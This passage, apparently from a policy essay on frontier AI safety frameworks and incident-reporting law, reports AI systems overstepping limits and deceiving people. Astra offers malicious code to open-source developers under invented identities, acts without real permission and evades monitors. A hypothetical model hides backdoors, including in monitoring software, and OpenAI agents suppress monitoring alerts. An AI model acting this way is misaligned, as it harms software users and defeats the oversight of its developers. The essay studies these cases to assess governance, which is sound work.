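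The same words also allow a less generous reading. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) interpreted the framework as a commitment to pause development once a model reached the threshold. If a suspicion doesn't count as reaching it, a lab can keep training for as long as it delays confirming the suspicion. OpenAI restarted its large run for future versions of Astra four days before it confirmed this suspicion. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had defined stronger security requirements and "started implementing" them, while some Astra training was already running under the new rules. If the halt applied from 7 August, that training was allowed only if OpenAI already had a Critical standard.

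OpenAI could settle whether it followed its plan by saying when it adopted the Critical standard and what the standard contains. In its announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, it listed many new controls but did not say which were part of that standard. It probably kept to the letter of its plan, but this is limited reassurance because the company writes the standard itself.

OpenAI could have taken the easier course of calling the evidence mixed and arguing that Astra wasn't Critical, but it didn't. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra before release, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. But when OpenAI's own experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser without guiding its research, it developed a working attack in 29 hours. The version it attacked turned out to lack some protections, but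 after another 12 hours Astra had adapted the attack to the official release.

The published plan let outsiders compare what OpenAI did with what it had said it would do. If the plan had not used the word "halt", a partial pause would have looked entirely voluntary. Readers could also see that OpenAI had not updated the framework first, although it had expected to. *OpenAI paces the frontier*, a newsletter article from during the pause, still gave April 2025 as the date of the last update. Outsiders could not see how much of the work on Astra had stopped, or what evidence OpenAI relied on when it restarted the large run.

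Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that a fixed delay matters less than whether labs give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but told Axios that the effort's length and strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. Astra went on sale four weeks after the first warning, and only people inside OpenAI can say whether that was enough time.

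### The result closest to Larkfield's

Before the release, AISI tested whether Astra would act much as Larkfield's model had. It based the test on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects, as Mythos 5 did in July. AISI gave Astra a hard hacking exercise that previous attempts had failed to solve, with internet access that someone seemed to have left on by accident. Other models simulated everything Astra's tools returned, so Astra couldn't reach any real system.

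When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent), according to the system card. Across these runs, it wrote malicious code and offered it to an open-source project outside the exercise, invented identities to deceive the developers, and made honest contributions to win their trust before offering the code. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 of 500.

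The drop helps only people who can foresee what they need to forbid. Anyone requesting a login page, including Larkfield's engineers, would be unlikely to think of forbidding backdoors. Astra usually recognized that there were limits. In a subset of runs that were especially likely to go wrong, it considered the limits of the exercise every time and still often broke them. It also often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

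The 12 per cent is not comparable with Larkfield's eleven backdoors in 1,000 jobs, because Larkfield's model was doing routine programming, whereas AISI had built a situation full of temptation. Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. AISI accepts that the result would be much weaker evidence of real conduct if Astra attacked only targets that it correctly believed were unreal, and was running further experiments to check whether it did. But in real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly believed that their targets were unreal. In a separate test, AISI found no instance of Astra sabotaging AI safety research, the kind of work where a backdoor could do Larkfield the most lasting damage.

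OpenAI published all of this on the day of release, with AISI's caveats. But its *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary published the same day, left out the attacks and said that Astra was better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* made a similar complaint about the launch announcement.

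The summary's claim was supported by evidence. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with Astra and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did. Astra behaved much better than Sol in these tests, but it still attacked strangers' software in an eighth of AISI's runs. Anyone judging the release needed to know both facts, and the summary gave only the improvement over Sol.

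The good results are also weaker evidence than they seem. Apollo Research, another outside tester, had three days to test Astra and found low rates of misbehaviour. But in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on the setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI reported that Astra had become harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. A detailed commentary, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, accepted the Critical finding but called several of OpenAI's claims about alignment unjustified. On 9 September OpenAI revised the system card to say that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

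OpenAI's leaders weighed this evidence and decided the safeguards were sufficient. People who disagree can cite the card as evidence against that decision, but they can't show that it broke a rule, because OpenAI never set a limit on the remaining risk. AI Lab Watch raised this problem when the framework came out, writing that it wasn't much of a commitment because OpenAI had said almost nothing about how sure it must be that safeguards work.

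### Anthropic and Mythos Preview

Four months before the Astra finding, Anthropic had also built a model that was unusually good at hacking, Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it withheld the model from general release and shared it with chosen partners through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Anthropic had no published rule for restricting a model because of its hacking ability. GovAI pointed out that the February rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had removed the references to cyber operations. Even the older version had listed hacking only as an ability under assessment. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to everyone without crossing any threshold for hacking, so it was stricter than its plan when it limited the release.

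That decision was probably right, but it gave outsiders no commitment to hold Anthropic to next time. They could not have predicted it from the policy, and if Anthropic had done the opposite, they could not have accused it of breaking a promise about hacking. The policy also had no test for who should get access or when the restriction should end. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the usual decision-makers, could settle both questions without an outside vote. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

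Under selective access, a private company decides whose software gets repaired first. A small hospital may run the same flawed program as a large bank, but it can't pressure Anthropic if the company picks the bank. But a general release would have given the model to attackers and defenders on the same day, and a short head start for defenders is worth something even if Anthropic chooses the recipients badly.

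The head start seems to have been short. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks on average, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. It also became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, succeeding in two of ten attempts. How long one lab's restraint could delay general access to this level of skill therefore depended on other labs.

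In June Anthropic released a safer version to the public. Dianne Penn, a head of product management there, defended the extra restrictions to Axios as "deliberately more conservative". Anthropic remained free to reverse both this decision and the April one.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The February 2026 rewrite raises a different problem, because Anthropic changed its promise before any model had required the company to act on it. Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would stop even if other labs did not.

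From the start, a footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any rival that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. GovAI concludes that the commitments had always been conditional, but that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that they were binding.

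In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of his reasons, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for that. He also writes that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. The public saw the new policy on 24 February, the day Anthropic adopted it, so outsiders who had relied on the old promise had no part in the months of debate inside the company.

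Anthropic gave its reasons in an announcement. It had expected its thresholds to be clear, but they turned out to be unclear. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. A large laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either, and by the time such a study ends, the company has a stronger model. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but such ambiguous evidence persuades few people, and American politics had moved towards competition and growth.

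Anthropic had also come to doubt that it could meet its future standards alone. It cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which judged that protection against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders thought that models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the protections ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the business so severely that the effect would be similar. He did not think such a pause would be good for safety if other companies carried on.

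Karnofsky's most interesting argument is that the staff who assess a model know that declaring it over the threshold could halt the business, and that this was distorting their assessments. This is plausible, and it should worry anyone who relies on a lab's test results. But it equally supports having somebody outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic could then have kept the pause and removed much of the pressure on its staff.

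The timing also deserves some suspicion. Anthropic rewrote its policy two weeks after the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model it had found hard to place below its threshold for automating AI research. A model met the old threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. As GovAI describes, Anthropic replaced this with a much higher threshold, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one, and dropped its commitment to the written case that the old threshold had required. Karnofsky denies that danger from current models prompted the rewrite, and a year of internal argument supports him. But Anthropic raised the threshold just as it was approaching it, so it can't expect outsiders to take its motives on trust.

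Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's review, at first viewed the change rather negatively but came to see it more positively. They think that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a believable alarm because it would have been a large sacrifice for Anthropic. They expect less reaction to a report in which the company admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead. They also fear that other labs will copy the weaker promises without the reports.

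They still conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and used the escape clause when the time came. To use the clause, Anthropic would have been tempted to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, whether or not that was true. Dropping the promise openly and adding new reporting duties seemed to them the best available choice.

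This is persuasive as advice to a company that has already decided it won't pause. For everyone else, a clear promise has some value even if the company later breaks it, because people can see the breach and demand an explanation. METR's original proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky helped develop, relied on this. Under it, a lab that carried on because of reckless rivals would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky would now tone that language down, since he doubts that the evidence will ever separate safe from unsafe so clearly. Anthropic must still publish its reasoning when it relies on a comparison with rivals, but it can do so without having to say that it exceeded a limit it had set for itself.

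Karnofsky credits the old, firmer policy with pushing Anthropic to make its models much more resistant to people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, which took work from many teams with other priorities. He argues that this effort depended on the embarrassment of missing a public goal and did not require an ironclad commitment. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it promises to grade itself publicly. If he is right, the roadmap should produce similar effort. The test will be what happens when Anthropic misses a demanding goal, since it has already said that these are not hard commitments.

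In August OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to have reversed their positions. OpenAI, whose halt provision was loosely worded, paused some of its training, while Anthropic said that it had no need to. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks for some training and somewhat longer for its largest run, so it does not show that a lab can stop alone for years, the timescale Karnofsky was writing about. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic said in June that it wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development, which is consistent with its position in August.

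According to Axios, Anthropic said in August that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed. If outsiders learn that Anthropic did not follow one of those safeguards, they can ask why the work is continuing.

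## What must labs disclose by law, to whom and when?

OpenAI told the public within a day that Astra might have reached its Critical level, but no law set that deadline. Since January 2026, however, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it can fine them if they don't. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The European Union has the AI Act and a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the Act.

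The American columns below follow the statutes as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York's law is known as the RAISE Act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
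| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Computing power used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Presumed risky above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | European AI Office |
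| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Which companies have to comply

In the three states, anyone who trains a general-purpose model above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents. Most of the other duties, and the fines for failing to report, apply only to large developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with a very dangerous model but little revenue would therefore have to report an incident but could not be fined under these provisions for failing to do so.

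California originally planned to include smaller companies. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold above $100 million to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer.

The computing power used to train a model is a rough guide to how dangerous it is. If a lab learns to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, the model can fall outside the law without being any safer. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but cannot make the changes itself.

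The European threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can also designate models below it. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. European officials can therefore learn of a model before any customer does. New York and Illinois will keep registers that list large developers, their owners and their contact details, but developers do not have to register each model.

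Suppose that Larkfield is large enough for all four sets of rules and does business in all four places.

### What gets published and what stays with officials

Under SB 53, Larkfield's published framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, security for unreleased weights, and response to critical safety incidents. Larkfield must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, a requirement that fits its situation well.

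Larkfield must publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases a new model. The report, which can be a system card, summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, critics could only complain. California can now fine a large developer that publishes no report for a model above the threshold.

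The duty to publish begins only when a company makes a model available to others. Letting an outside evaluator test the model doesn't trigger this duty, and neither does giving it to 300 of the company's own engineers.

State officials would hear more, because Larkfield would have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It would send these every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chose and reported to the office. In New York and Illinois, a company can use a different schedule only if officials agree. None of the three laws sets how often a company must carry out these assessments, so the quality of the summaries depends on the company's own work.

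The public cannot obtain these summaries because all three states exempt them from public records requests. California lets only staff with a specific need to know read them. Companies can also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years, but they don't need an official's approval first.

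In Europe, companies that sign the Code give the AI Office a framework and a report on each model that explains why they consider its risks acceptable. They publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. The Code covers a model's whole life, including its development, but a recital in the AI Act leaves out models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Larkfield might try to use that recital for its engineers' model, but it would struggle if the engineers were using the model to build the company's products.

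### What counts as an incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. It means any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

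The definition of deception leaves out anything that happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

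Deception is the only item on the list that a company may have to report before anyone is harmed. Whether Larkfield has to report anything therefore depends mostly on whom its model deceived and where.

### Larkfield's timetable

If Larkfield discovers only that its model can plant a backdoor when told to, it has no incident to report in any of the four places. Californian officials might read about the ability in a quarterly summary. The public might read about it when the model goes on sale, if Larkfield treats the ability as a catastrophic risk and includes it in its assessment. The public may never find out if Larkfield never sells the model.

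The eleven backdoors that the model planted in a test without being asked are harder to classify. The model hid them from simulated employers, so a state would have to argue that this amounted to deceiving Larkfield itself. Larkfield could also rely on the exception for evaluations. A state could answer that Larkfield had set 1,000 routine programming jobs and done nothing to draw the behaviour out. The exception fits AISI's exercise with Astra much better, because AISI set out to tempt the model.

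The exception is reasonable because without it, a lab would have to file a report each time its testers succeeded in provoking a model, and it might test less as a result. But Larkfield's lawyers would probably advise that the eleven backdoors are not reportable, and no outsider would know they had considered the question. The finding could reach officials in a confidential summary of internal risks. The public would learn of it only if Larkfield released the model and included the finding in its report, or chose to disclose it earlier.

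Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident involves actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so simulated backdoors would not qualify.

Labs often don't have to report a backdoor that a model leaves in real software. If Larkfield's model leaves one in a customer's online shop, the model has deceived the customer. Thieves might empty every account and still do far less than $1 billion of damage. The three state laws would not require Larkfield to report this as a critical safety incident, although other laws or its contract might require it to warn the shop.

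The result changes if the backdoor is in the software Larkfield uses to monitor its models. The model has then deceived its developer during real work and weakened the developer's monitoring. Larkfield would still have to judge whether this showed materially increased catastrophic risk, but it would have trouble arguing that it didn't. Suppose Larkfield finds such a backdoor at noon on Monday 4 January 2027 and immediately understands what it is.

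| Deadline | Who has to hear |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 5 January, noon | A suitable authority, such as the police, but only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Thursday 7 January, noon | The New York office, and the Illinois agency and Attorney General |
| Saturday 9 January | The European AI Office, if the backdoor amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Tuesday 19 January | California's Office of Emergency Services |
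| 1 January 2028 | Lawmakers in California and New York, through anonymised totals |
| 1 January 2029 | Lawmakers in Illinois, through anonymised totals |

The European Code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The time starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

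Larkfield would probably not recognize the backdoor immediately, and its engineers might argue for three weeks about whether it was an ordinary bug. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so Larkfield could say that it discovered the incident only when the argument ended. That would be harder in New York and Illinois, where the 72 hours can start as soon as the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If an engineer had written on 4 January that the code looked deliberate, and had given good reasons, that message could show that the report was late.

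The report can be short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short, plain statement of what happened. The forms in all three states also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. None of these items covers what the company will do next. Larkfield could report the backdoor on time without telling any state whether its engineers were still using the model. New York's new office may write rules requiring more information after an incident, which could fill this gap.

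All three states exempt incident reports from public records requests. Officials can share the reports with other parts of government, but the annual reports contain only anonymised, aggregated information. A reader in 2028 might therefore learn that a developer had reported an incident, but not that the developer was Larkfield.

### A plan can comply and promise almost nothing

The state can prove a breach more easily when a company's promise is exact. Suppose Larkfield's framework has many pages about its committees and tests, but only one sentence about what happens after a finding like this: "The chief executive will review the evidence and take appropriate action." If she reads the evidence for ten minutes and lets the engineers carry on, she has kept that promise. A competitor that had promised to suspend internal use within a day, but took two days, would risk a fine of up to $1 million.

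California's legislators knew they were letting companies decide what to put in the plans. According to a State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53, the bill set no particular standards for the plans and required a developer only to explain "whether and how" it dealt with catastrophic risks. The final law requires the plans to cover more subjects but still sets no minimum response to a dangerous finding.

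*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes California's law as a lighter touch, with requirements that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. The law followed Governor Gavin Newsom's veto in September 2024 of a stricter bill, SB 1047, which critics had attacked for creating new liability and requiring a way to shut models down. A law that left some content open may have been the only kind that could pass. It also gives the state companies' written promises to compare, and legislators could later turn the best of them into a minimum for every company.

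New York will require a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. This should rule out a one-page plan, but a framework could still describe a weak procedure in detail.

Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit starting in 2028. The auditor can see unredacted material and must report whether the company has substantially complied, including with its own framework. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor could establish whether Larkfield's chief executive had reviewed the evidence. But if she had, the auditor could find full compliance even though the engineers were still using the model.

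A company can also change its plan, and none of the three states' laws makes it wait before a weaker plan takes effect. It has 30 days to publish a material change, with a justification. If Larkfield had promised to suspend internal use, it could delete the promise, leave the model running, and publish the new text 30 days later. It could not make materially misleading statements about its compliance in the meantime, and a judge might view the timing unfavorably.

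The EU comes closest to closing this gap, because the AI Act requires a company to assess and reduce systemic risks as well as describe how it does so. Larkfield would still propose its own line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, but the Commission could dispute it. A vague plan would not protect Larkfield if the Commission found that the company had failed to reduce a serious risk.

### How OpenAI turned the duties into steps

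OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's official framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of the framework that the European Code requires. Its legal status matters because California can fine a company for departing from its own framework, and OpenAI's best-known promises are in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI promises, for example, to halt development at the Critical level. The Governance Framework describes its highest level of hacking ability, Tier 3, in nearly the same words, but contains no promise to halt development when a model reaches it. Its general rule is that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high until further measures sufficiently reduce that risk.

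A court might read the two documents together, since OpenAI says both describe its practices and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. OpenAI could reply that it chose only one of them as its legal framework and that the halt isn't in that one. Until a court decides, outsiders can't be sure that California could fine OpenAI for breaking its most definite promise.

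The Governance Framework deals more directly with Larkfield's problem. It has three tiers for loss of control, and one of OpenAI's examples for Tier 2 is a model that can insert "hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review". Larkfield would find this hard to apply, because its reviewers can't know how many backdoors they missed. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and doesn't specify a response to Tier 2.

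When something goes wrong, OpenAI follows a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which the Governance Framework outlines:

1. A monitor, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press draws attention to a possible incident.
2. Staff decide whether it qualifies, judge how severe it is, and notify the appropriate teams.
3. Response teams investigate the cause and extent, and contain the damage if necessary.
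4. OpenAI checks whether any law requires a report and whether it should tell anyone voluntarily.
5. If a report is due, OpenAI gathers the information and sends it to the authorities by the deadline.

The plan covers more kinds of event than the law does, so staff should examine some that turn out not to be reportable. That would help at Larkfield, where somebody would at least have to look at the eleven backdoors and record a judgement. But the outline sets no time limit for classifying an event and doesn't name the person who decides whether to report it. If staff finished investigating before they considered whether the law required a report, they could easily miss a 72-hour deadline in New York.

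The document covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. OpenAI does not explain which cases. It names its subsidiaries OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for complying with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited with the European Code. Regulators therefore know which company to pursue, but they would have to look elsewhere to find out which individuals made a decision.

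For models covered by the European rules, OpenAI promises to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Those grounds could include a serious incident or a new use of the model inside OpenAI's systems that materially increases the risk. If Larkfield had made this promise and found the same fault in an older model already on sale, it would have to reassess that model without waiting for the next release.

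### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early public accusation under SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group argued this rating required safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

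OpenAI answered that it was confident it had complied. It called the wording of its Preparedness Framework ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

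This reading has some support in the framework, which lets a company meet the requirement by showing that a model cannot act alone for long enough to do severe harm. But OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

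The timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. OpenAI explained its rule in the system card for the model to which the rule applied. If a company can wait until then to explain unclear wording, it has a reason to write unclear rules. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks, but it tells courts to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes, and a judge could use that instruction to reach a similar result.

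The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Only the Attorney General can sue for fines under SB 53, so the Midas Project could not use the law to take its complaint to court. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law demands so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

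### California sues under older laws

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In August a coalition of 15 states demanded more information, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* records. Bonta's office issued an investigative subpoena in October.

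IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Both rely on general law that predates SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he also said publicly that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

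OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem. Its spokesperson said the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major lab had identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The older laws allow the state to seek more kinds of remedies than SB 53, which provides only for fines when a company breaks its framework or fails to report. Bonta wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks fines of $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation, so it would take 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53.

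It is also unclear whether SB 53 required a report about the Hugging Face incident, possibly the best-known AI incident of the year. The press accounts mention no deaths and no damage approaching $1 billion, so the answer probably depends on the law's clause about deception. The models escaped during a test, and lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI had designed it to elicit that behaviour.

According to the complaint, OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. IBTimes UK notes that the company had reported these cases to the state, and that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta could use the number in a public lawsuit, but if the state had received it only through incident reports under SB 53, nobody could have obtained it with a public records request.

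The complaint also cites a finding OpenAI published in October that is closer to Larkfield's worst case. The Associated Press reported that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent had done so deceptively during ordinary work, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. The public has no right to know whether OpenAI filed a report.

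Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 strengthened to require monitoring of models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security. This would cover an event like the one at Hugging Face even without a death or a billion-dollar loss. It would help less in the Larkfield case, because a backdoor in a company's own monitoring software may not affect any other organisation. OpenAI's separate proposal for stronger protection against models that get round internal security controls comes closer to covering that case.

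### The federal government

No federal law imposes equivalent duties, and the Trump administration has tried to limit the states' laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House executive order that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding to do so. In September 2025, the Federal Communications Commission suggested that it might use its authority to override state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed this, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

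New York enacted a milder version of its RAISE Act. The original allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, IAPP reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, with fines a tenth as large, on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois enacted its own law in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, since developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion.

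Federal officials rely largely on companies' cooperation to learn about a model before its release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI also warned the White House about Astra voluntarily. Under such arrangements, Larkfield could choose whether to let federal testers examine its model, and the public would have no right to the results.

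California and New York can each accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of their own incident-reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A company that chose to follow the federal standard would break state law if it failed to meet it, so even federal guidance could become binding on that company. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, but California would not, so its officials might no longer receive them. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

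A lawsuit could weaken all these laws before Congress acts. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the company calls this requirement compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. A lower court refused to suspend the law, and SpaceXAI appealed.

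The effect on other laws depends on how strict a test the appeal judges choose. California wants a lenient test, which would make it easier for states to require companies to disclose facts. SpaceXAI wants the strictest test, which few disclosure laws would survive. If SpaceXAI wins on that ground, Larkfield could use the same argument against having to publish a framework at all.

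## Who is entitled to know in advance?

If a court struck down these disclosure laws, Larkfield would have no legal duty to publish its response plan, but people might still have a moral claim to see it. They might also have a moral claim to the finding about the eleven backdoors. Larkfield could publish the plan years before any model made it necessary, but the finding helps people only if they learn of it before the harm occurs.

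Suppose Larkfield also gives away a program for managing appointments, and the latest version includes some code that Larkfield's model wrote. A hospital that runs the program needs the finding as soon as possible. A voter who has never heard of the program can do little with the finding, but could use the plan to judge whether to trust the company with such models.

### Risks that other people did not accept

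The most direct argument concerns the hospital's patients, and it has three premises:

1. By leaving the model with its engineers, Larkfield exposes the patients to a risk of serious harm.
2. The patients did not accept this risk and can't avoid it.
3. Anyone who exposes people to such a risk owes them reasons.

If all three are true, Larkfield owes the patients reasons, and it should give them while an objection could still change something.

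The first premise is probably true. If each of the 300 engineers gave the model one job per working day for three weeks, it did 4,500 jobs. At the rate found in the tests, about 50 of them would have contained a backdoor. Real work may differ from the tests, but nobody at Larkfield has checked whether it does.

The second premise is true of many people besides the patients. Shrader-Frechette (*Risk*, 1998) notes that people more often choose individual risks, such as eating fatty food, while others tend to impose societal risks on them, such as those from natural gas plants. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, applies a similar contrast to AI. A driver can reduce her own risk by wearing a seat belt, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society once companies have deployed it widely.

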